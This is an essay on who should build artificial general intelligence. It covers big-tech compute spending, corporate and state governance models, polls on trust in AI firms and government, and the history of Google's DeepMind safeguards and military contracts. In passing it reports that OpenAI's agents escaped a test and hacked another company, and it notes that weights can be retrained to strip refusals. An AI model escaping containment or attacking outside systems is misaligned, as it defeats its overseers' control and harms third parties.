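# Who should build AGI: big technology companies, governments or the public

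## Who could build AGI, and what it would mean to trust them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A few companies, most of them American and several among the richest in the world, are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether they should. Some would leave the work to them under existing law. Others want closer regulation, a public share in the companies, a government project, an international project, or models that anyone may download and alter. Under any of these arrangements, someone will decide what the system learns, who may use it and when it is safe enough to release.

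### What the terms mean

There is no agreed test for AGI. Some definitions require it to match people in most paid work, others in every intellectual task a human can do. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, lists several researchers who dispute the concept itself, and argues that its vagueness helps the people who sell it, because investment keeps coming when nobody can check their promises about an undefined future. Even if that argument is wrong, a company's promise to behave differently once it has AGI means little unless someone outside the company can determine when it has AGI.

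A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines the term more narrowly for regulation, as the largest models yet by computing power used in training, which may also endanger national security. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay secret. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The host is the organisation that pays for and controls AGI work and decides what to do with the result.

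### Why the work sits in large firms

Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, meaning buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For the year, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, with up to $88 billion more from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

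Not all of this spending goes toward AGI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion of it on its cloud division, which serves ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. Alphabet, however, told investors that the vast majority of its spending for the quarter went into technical infrastructure for AI. The totals are best treated as an upper limit on what the four firms spend on frontier work.

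The money buys data centres larger than any that existed a few years ago. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site at New Carlisle in Indiana first in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About four in five of the institute's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

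Universities have far less computing power than this. In November 2025 the University of Texas at Austin claimed the most AI computing power in academia, with more than 5,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which models train), in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. More than 4,000 of them were for Horizon, the largest academic supercomputer in the United States. Its data centre takes 15 to 20 megawatts, according to TACC, the university's computing centre, which is at most a fiftieth of what New Carlisle takes. Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026 (the H100 is the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit). Even if each Texan chip counts as two or three H100s, Prometheus had at least fifty times as much computing power. UT Austin's *Texas Advanced Computing Center to Lead Groundbreaking NSF Computing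 Facility* (2024) announced an initial $457 million from the National Science Foundation for construction, which would have covered about thirteen hours of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

Pooling computing power did not close the gap either. Around 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the National AI Research Resource, the shared American pool for researchers, amounted to roughly 5,000 H100 chips, while Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000. Industry also produces far more notable models than academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 from industry in 2025 and one from academia, in a list that Epoch AI curates by hand.

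Belfield expects the gap between the largest technology companies and smaller developers to grow. He calculates that if past trends continue, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and require 5 gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much without partnering with one of the giants. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known younger developers, both have such partners. Anthropic uses Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses Oracle's in Abilene. The developer of AGI may therefore depend on a data center owner whose interests differ from its own.

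The argument assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that more computing power will keep producing better models. Methods that need less computing power would weaken the argument. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). But Grok 4 dates from 2025, and catching up with an existing model on several benchmarks does not show that a developer could reach the frontier first.

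### Trust and trustworthiness

An institution is trusted if people have confidence in it, which opinion polls can measure, and trustworthy if it deserves that confidence. Advertising can increase trust in an institution without making it more trustworthy, and a careful institution with a poor reputation may deserve more trust than it gets. The question of who should build AGI is mainly about trustworthiness, although an institution that nobody trusts will struggle to keep its mandate.

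Schneier and Sanders (2024) say in *Trust Issues* that trustworthy models must be developed transparently, under incentives that match the public interest. An open and well-meaning host could meet both conditions and still be bad at the job, or could later change its mind with nobody in a position to object. It is more useful to ask of every host whether it is competent, what it is rewarded for, who can stop it, and whether outsiders can check what it says.

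Competence includes building the system, keeping it under control and preventing its theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Any ministry or university that took over the work would also have to protect the system's weights from these threats.

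The organisations that could build AGI have different incentives. Late in October 2026 Alphabet reported slowing growth in advertising and admitted that it earns less from searches in its AI Mode. Its shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day (The Business Times, *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026), and the company said it was working to bring more advertisements to AI Mode. Shareholders reward profit, and they reward safety only to the extent that accidents cost money. Officials have other incentives, such as winning an election, avoiding blame or beating a rival country, which do not necessarily favour caution either.

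Stopping a host takes legal authority, timely information and the willingness to act. A board that can dismiss the chief executive but learns of a danger only through the chief executive has the authority but can't count on timely information. Outsiders also have limited information. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of several of their largest models. Developers could publish more or give independent auditors confidential access. Confidential access may suit dangerous systems better, provided the auditors can make their findings public.

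### Forms of control

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Amazon and Microsoft work this way, so investors with enough votes could in principle replace the leadership. Courts give directors wide latitude in business decisions.

Alphabet and Meta each have one class of shares with one vote per share and another, held by insiders, with ten; Alphabet also has a class with none. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of its votes between them, and Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of Meta's by himself. Other shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot outvote the founders. Alphabet kept its spending plan when its share price fell. Defenders of the arrangement say it frees founders to think beyond the next quarter. A founder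 could use that freedom to pay for precautions that the market would not reward, but could as easily use it to override everyone who urged them. Only the founders who control the votes and, beyond them, the state can stop either company.

A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute its surplus. Its board, which often picks its own successors, must serve the stated purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can go to court if it does not. A nonprofit struggles to raise as much money as frontier AI requires because it cannot sell shares.

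A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the directors balanced the two. The members of the public whom the company is meant to benefit cannot sue, so the duty protects them only if a shareholder chooses to enforce it.

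Ministers or a president appoint a state agency's leaders, a legislature approves its budget, and courts can review its actions. Voters have indirect influence over all of them. For defence and intelligence work, secrecy laws limit what legislators, judges and voters can see.

### The main positions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, supports letting private firms build AGI under ordinary law. Belsunces Gonçalves, an opponent, reads his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as free-market fundamentalism that treats democratic government as an obstacle. A milder argument for private firms is that contract, competition and liability law already bind them, and that rules written for a technology nobody yet understands will mostly protect incumbents. Europe's new product liability directive, for example, covers software, including AI, and doesn't require claimants to prove fault. But liability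 applies after the harm is done, and it works badly when the damage exceeds what the firm could pay.

Belfield is among those who would let companies keep building AGI but regulate them. Companies would notify the government before a very large training run, report on their security and their biggest data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Later, they might also need a regulator's approval before a training run or a release. A government could enforce oversight by barring companies that refused it from accumulating chips. Such rules may not last. Belfield counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the first steps, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

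In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) defends a form of public ownership in which the state holds a small, passive stake in AI companies. The shares would carry few or no votes and belong to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. This would give citizens some of the profit without giving the state a say over what models produce. Kalash acknowledges the risk that a government that earns money from an AI company may hesitate to investigate it.

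Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is the person most often associated with the idea of a government AGI project. In a 2024 essay, he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development for national security reasons. Supporters of a government project want military-grade security and a single chain of command. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects state influence to grow through subsidies, purchasing and export controls instead.

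Belfield also proposes a design for an international project, in which a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States with its allies, would carry out frontier training runs at shared, heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country. But he concedes that the institutions might take decades to build, which is a serious weakness if AGI arrives sooner.

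Schneier and Sanders favour open development together with public AI, meaning models that public bodies pay for and direct. They say that free weights are not enough. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data secret, and people who downloaded a model had no say in how Meta would build the next one. Their examples of real openness include BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration trained on public computers with freely licensed data and code. Opponents reply that nobody can recall weights once they are released. Openness also does more to spread the use of a model than the ability to make one, since the largest training runs still need the largest data centres.

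### The case for companies and the case against

Big technology companies already have the money and the engineers, and private investors bear the first losses if the project fails. The companies can sign a power contract or change a research plan without waiting for a budget vote. Because there are several of them, customers can leave a developer that behaves badly, rivals have a strong incentive to expose its mistakes, and no single organisation holds all the power that AGI might bring.

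Parts of this case are weaker than they look. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and the industry is borrowing more. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a failure would spread through the rest of the market, so people who never chose to take the risk would share the losses. The rivals also depend on one another. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which belong to a competitor, Musk's SpaceXAI. Rivalry gives companies a reason to watch each other, but also a reason to spend less time on safety to avoid falling behind. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics and have modelled it formally. A race between states would create the same pressure.

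Schneier and Sanders complain that a handful of companies decide in secret which data and whose values go into the models, and that they do so to enrich their owners. The defense that companies earn profit by serving customers is fair for most products but less convincing for AGI, because much of the possible harm would fall on people who are not customers.

The objection about power would hold even if the companies were careful and honest, because nobody elected them. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of AGI presents private actors as the rightful stewards of humanity's technological future and pushes democratic oversight aside. His evidence is what industry leaders say and write, which can show how they justify their position but not that anyone else would do better. In a democracy, a government that took over the work would have a mandate from voters. But any government that took it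 over would control AGI as well as the police and the army, which no company controls.

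## How far people trust AI companies, markets and governments

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in those leaders, 29% said not so much, 21% said some and 3% said a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Worry is weaker than distrust, since a person can think well of a company's leaders and still fear that they are doing too little.

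Both polls followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, but distrust was common before then. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for an advocacy group, about 70% did not trust technology companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety", while 12% did. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac polled in March 2026 thought organisations representing their interests were driving AI development. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the summer's incidents had no visible effect on this.

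Americans also worry more about who uses AI than about AI acting by itself. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first group would still worry about a developer with perfect technical control of its systems if the wrong people were in charge.

These figures describe reputation, and many respondents know little about the companies they are judging. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll of 1,690 adults, found that only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. The same poll asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure. Companies that ask for regulation therefore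 get little credit for it, but these answers are poor evidence of what their executives intend.

AI companies have a better reputation in the United States than social media companies, but a worse one than banks. Verasight asked whether various industries do more good or more harm, and 37% of respondents said AI companies do more harm, while 27% said more good. Oil and gas companies had almost the same result, at 40% and 25%. The share saying more harm was 51% for social media companies and 20% for banks.

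### Markets and large firms

Some of the distrust of AI companies is part of a wider loss of confidence in American institutions. The polling company Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone between 1 and 15 June 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in each of 17 institutions. In *June Wave 1* (2026), 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies and 17% in big business. The average for the 14 institutions that Gallup has rated every year since 1993 was 27%, one percentage point above the record low.

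Confidence in large technology companies has nevertheless fallen from 32% in 2020, when Gallup first asked about them, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The share with very little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41% in a single year, and no other institution on Gallup's list had a comparable rise. Gallup did not ask for reasons, so AI may be only one of several causes. Among adults under 35, 56% had very little confidence in these companies, twice the share among those aged 55 and over.

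Gallup's 20% and Quinnipiac's 24% are not directly comparable. Gallup counts only its top two answers, leaving out the 38% who had "some" confidence, while most of Quinnipiac's 24% had "some" trust. Counted Quinnipiac's way, 58% of Americans have at least some confidence in large technology companies. The questions also have different subjects, and people may judge a company whose products they use every day differently from the executives who run AI developers.

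Americans like markets better than they like large firms. In an August 2025 Gallup survey, 54% viewed capitalism positively, down from 60% in 2021, and 39% viewed socialism positively. The poll covered 1,094 adults, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* reports positive ratings of 81% for free enterprise, 95% for small business and 37% for big business, which was down from 52% in 2019. Free enterprise rated 27 points higher than capitalism, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing to an economist.

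Gallup later asked 2,020 adults to say in their own words what they liked and disliked about one of the systems. Fox 10 Phoenix's *New study shows how Americans feels on free enterprise, capitalism and socialism* (2026) reports that 29% credited capitalism with innovation, competition and efficiency, while 21% complained of corporate power, monopolies and market abuse. The main complaints about socialism were inefficiency and government overreach. These complaints are close to the standard objections to leaving AGI with a few companies and to handing it to the state, and a person can easily hold both.

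### Governments

People can distrust both companies and government. In Gallup's June poll, 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, and 27% each in the presidency and the Supreme Court, compared with 61% in the military and 38% in higher education. Initial public trust in a government AGI project would therefore depend heavily on whether a political appointee or a general appeared to be in charge, even though both would answer to the same president.

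Americans are also dissatisfied with how their politicians handle AI. In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Nine days earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independent voters sided with the Democrats on AI, even though a vast majority of them disapproved of the Democrats' work in Congress. Both results could be true if independents preferred the Democrats on AI without thinking much of either party.

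Large majorities want the government to do more to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a June Verasight poll, 81% said they would let the federal government block the release of an AI system that posed a risk.

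Support for government regulation of AI does not extend to government use of it. The Rainey Center, a think tank, asked voters about large federal contracts with technology companies for AI in areas such as law enforcement and immigration. More voters disapproved than approved of every government use it tested, according to *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. This is awkward for advocates of a state project to build AGI, because the government would both own and use the system.

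When pollsters make people choose between government and industry, the result depends heavily on the options offered. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, and the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Industry led only because the list divided government into three options, which together received 61%. Verasight asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes over safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

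Voters are split much more evenly on a general question about power. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a 2026 poll in which 52% of voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government.

### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more hostile to large companies than Republicans are, and more favourable to regulation and public ownership. Independents are closer to Democrats on the questions about AI.

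| Question and date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, June 2026 | 13% | 19% | 29% | Gallup |
| Positive view of big business, August 2025 | 17% | 36% | 60% | Gallup |
| Positive view of capitalism, August 2025 | 42% | 51% | 74% | Gallup |
| Positive view of socialism, August 2025 | 66% | 38% | 14% | Gallup |
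| Distrust technology companies to prioritise AI safety, November 2025 | 78% | 75% | 58% | Demand Progress |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, February–March 2026 | 77% | 72% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Party differences over particular institutions can change quickly when the party in power changes. Axios (2026), which ranks company reputations with the polling firm Harris, found that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. OpenAI changed a good deal in those two years, but the president also changed. In Gallup's June poll, confidence in the presidency differed by 70 points between the parties.

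Trust in government as a regulator has moved in the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey, reports that Democrats have become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats want more regulation but have less faith in the administration that would carry it out. Any arrangement that depends on public trust in the government would probably lose one party's confidence at each change of president, which is an argument for an agency with some independence from elected officials.

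### Other countries

Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest figures came from Southeast Asia, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI well and 47% had little or none, according to The Washington Times (2026). This figure may be higher partly because Pew asked about the country rather than the government.

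Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted foreign powers to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Several of the countries belong to the European Union, which raises its figure. An AGI project under American control would start with the trust of only a minority in most of these countries, and a Chinese project would have less.

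Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. People had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest, and the least in governments and companies. Universities and research institutions, the most trusted civilian institutions, lack the computing power to train a frontier model. That may be partly why people trust them, since universities have never had to decide whether to release a dangerous system worth billions of dollars.

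### AI researchers

AI researchers know more about the companies developing AI than the public does, though many also work for those companies. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

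The AI researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 trusted the military less than the public did. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Americans put the armed forces and university researchers first among the groups they trusted to develop AI. A military project could therefore be popular with voters and still struggle to recruit the people it needed. But the 2019 survey was done before ChatGPT and before frontier training became so expensive, so the AI researchers may rate companies differently now.

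Later evidence suggests that expertise makes people more hopeful about AI but not much more trusting. Stanford HAI reports that 69% of experts expected AI to benefit the economy, compared with 21% of the American public, and 84% of experts expected it to benefit medical care, compared with 44% of the public. When Pew surveyed about a thousand American AI experts in 2024, just over half had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and just over half had little or none in the government to regulate it. Ignorance of the technology therefore probably doesn't fully explain public distrust.

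### Public ownership

Most Americans support a public share in AI companies, at least when a pollster describes the idea briefly. In June 2026, Verasight asked about a senator's proposal to make the companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". A random half of the respondents read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, whose bill it was, and the other half read only "a Senator". Support was 64% among those who saw Sanders's name and 69% among those who didn't.

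A difference of five points between two groups of about 850 people could easily be chance. The effect on Republicans was larger. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 59% of them supported the transfer when the question left out Sanders's name and 48% when it included it. Without his name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents supported it. Only 14% of Republicans had told Gallup the year before that they viewed socialism positively, so many of them must accept a measure that its opponents would call socialist, as long as it isn't described that way.

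The 69% probably overstates firm support, because the question had no "not sure" option. When other questions in the same survey offered that option, between 33% and 56% of respondents chose it. Questions about the speed of AI development show how much the option can affect results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans held that view in February 2026 and 16% were unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the share to 75%. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found 71% in May, in results that add up to 100% without any unsure respondents.

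Verasight's question also left out most of what people would argue about if Congress took up the bill, including whether the fund would vote on how the companies develop AI and what existing shareholders, such as pension funds, would lose. Half of the stock is far more than the small, passive stake that Kalash defends. Some supporters may want a share of the profits and others public control, and a fund without votes would satisfy only the first group.

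## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the safeguards attached to it

Google has hosted AGI work for longer than any other large technology company. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 to build AGI. The founders attached conditions to the sale, hoping to limit what Google could do with their work.

### The sale and its conditions

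Google did not announce the price. IT Pro's *Google to acquire AI company DeepMind* cited a figure of $400 million from the website Re/code, while Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* gave about $500 million. Three years after the sale, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* gave £400 million, which was about $650 million in 2014.

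Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety. The founders also wanted Google to keep their technology out of military and intelligence work, and Hassabis later said Google had agreed. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders could not tell what the promise about military work covered, or whether it would still apply if Google reorganised the laboratory.

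Drawing on a magazine profile of Hassabis, 9to5Google's 2019 article *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The two sides signed it in the year before the sale, according to a person familiar with the transaction. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

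This was a remarkable concession on paper, but without an agreed test for AGI, Google and DeepMind could have disagreed about when the board's control began. The clause on AGI also gave the board no say over the less capable systems that would come first. Google does not claim that its current Gemini models, which the Pentagon uses, are AGI.

### The ethics board

The public learned of the board from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met, but got no on-the-record answer for two years. In January 2016 Hassabis said the board had convened, that it was internal and confidential, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not name them.

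Other accounts of the council are rumours or come from people with interests of their own. 9to5Google repeated a rumour that all three founders were members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which Hassabis and Google's leaders attended. One of Musk's aides told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he went on to co-found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

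The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the board. He told The Guardian that a board concerned with long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly, and that he could not think of another small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the members' names had to be secret. A company can keep a board's discussions confidential and still publish the board's membership, powers and meeting dates. Without that information, the board could not give outsiders a reason to trust Google, however good its advice was.

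### Attempts to leave Google

DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to obtain a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson, a journalist whose book *Supremacy* tells the story, summarised the plan in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview with Hendrix (2024). DeepMind would have become what its leaders called a global interest corporation, somewhere between a charity and a United Nations body. A board of eminent outsiders would have governed it if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the United Nations and various universities, and Olson says some of them agreed to serve.

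In May 2021, seven years after the sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks over DeepMind's autonomy had failed. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Their proposals included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups and, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), a partial spin-out. Alphabet ended the negotiations in April. Tallinn had described a neutral board, but Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

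Google's reasons for keeping control of DeepMind are not well documented, but they can be inferred. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. If Google had let the laboratory go, it would have had to either keep funding research it could no longer direct or let other investors take over both the funding and the results. Olson's explanation is that large technology companies optimise for profit and growth. But shareholder pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Alphabet's founders had enough votes to back the plan.

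DeepMind's side of the dispute is much better documented than Google's. The Wall Street Journal relied on people familiar with the founders' plans, and Olson interviewed former employees. Sebastian Mallaby based his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and interviews with rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow. These sources are good evidence of what DeepMind wanted, but they may make its motives look purer and Google's more selfish than they were.

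The plan had its own problems. DeepMind's founders would have chosen the first board, so the public would have had no more say in who sat on it than in who sat on Alphabet's. A former president would have brought prestige, but not necessarily the ability to judge whether an AI system is safe. An independent DeepMind would also still have needed a lot of computing power, probably from Google or one of its competitors.

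### Patient records and the independent reviewers

DeepMind was more open about its work in health care. In 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a National Health Service hospital trust in London, to develop Streams, an app that used patients' records to help clinicians identify acute kidney injury sooner. Critics complained that DeepMind had more control over the records than the law allows a data processor, an organisation that handles personal data only on another's behalf.

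The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, investigated for over a year and reached its findings in 2017. Julian Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, says the regulator noted serious failings at the Royal Free but concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. The hospital, which had supplied the records, therefore took the blame. A technology company in this position can stay within the law when its client does not, even though the client may know far less about the technology.

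Huppert, a former member of Parliament, had a stake in the matter because he chaired a panel of nine independent reviewers that DeepMind's health unit appointed in 2016. While the regulator was investigating, the panel commissioned its own legal advice, which also cleared DeepMind. DeepMind paid for the advice, but Huppert doubts that the company knew which lawyers the panel had hired until they had finished.

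The reviewers had unusual freedom. They could ask for any information except confidential patient data, spend a budget on their own inquiries and tell the press whatever they wanted. They had to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents. They hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre, and published the full results, which included a few minor failings. When Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, it replied that it already knew its software was secure.

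DeepMind Health's review panel lasted two and a half years. Google moved the applied health work into a new division, Google Health, and returned the research to the rest of DeepMind. Neither Google Health nor DeepMind adopted a similar review system, and in April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported that the panel was closing. The reorganisation raised fears about privacy, because DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google's accounts or products. DeepMind said the hospitals would still control the data.

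Huppert calls the results mixed. He says the panel improved how the health unit worked but did not show that the unit was trustworthy, partly because journalists took each small criticism as a hint of something worse. He also sees a structural weakness in the reviewers having signed no confidentiality agreements, which meant DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet's plans. They could inspect the health unit closely but had little insight into Alphabet, which had the power to abolish it.

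### The 2019 council and the merger

In the spring of 2019, Google created an external council to advise the whole company on AI. According to Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the council was to have eight members and meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Another member ran a drone company, which revived an argument about military work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, before it could give any advice.

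The staff had a legitimate complaint, but conservatives would also have one if a council were dissolved because one of its members was a conservative. A body that oversees AGI on behalf of the public will have to include people who strongly disagree. Its members have little reason to risk controversy if the company can dissolve it as soon as one arises.

In April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had attracted millions of users, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. His authority within Google grew, but he was now responsible for the company's most important commercial technology, in direct competition with OpenAI. It is unclear whether the Ethics and Safety Review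 Agreement survived the merger.

### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

Google made a broader promise about military work in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several had resigned. Google gave up the project and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance technologies.

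In February 2025 Google removed that pledge. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the change, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The post argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision. Even if the argument about democracies is right, Google alone decided when the pledge no longer applied.

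Google's military work then expanded quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Gemini and is open to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon with AI agents for unclassified work. Google signed a contract for classified work on 27 April, the same day that more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it. In their letter, they argued that Google's representatives could not know how the Pentagon used AI on classified networks.

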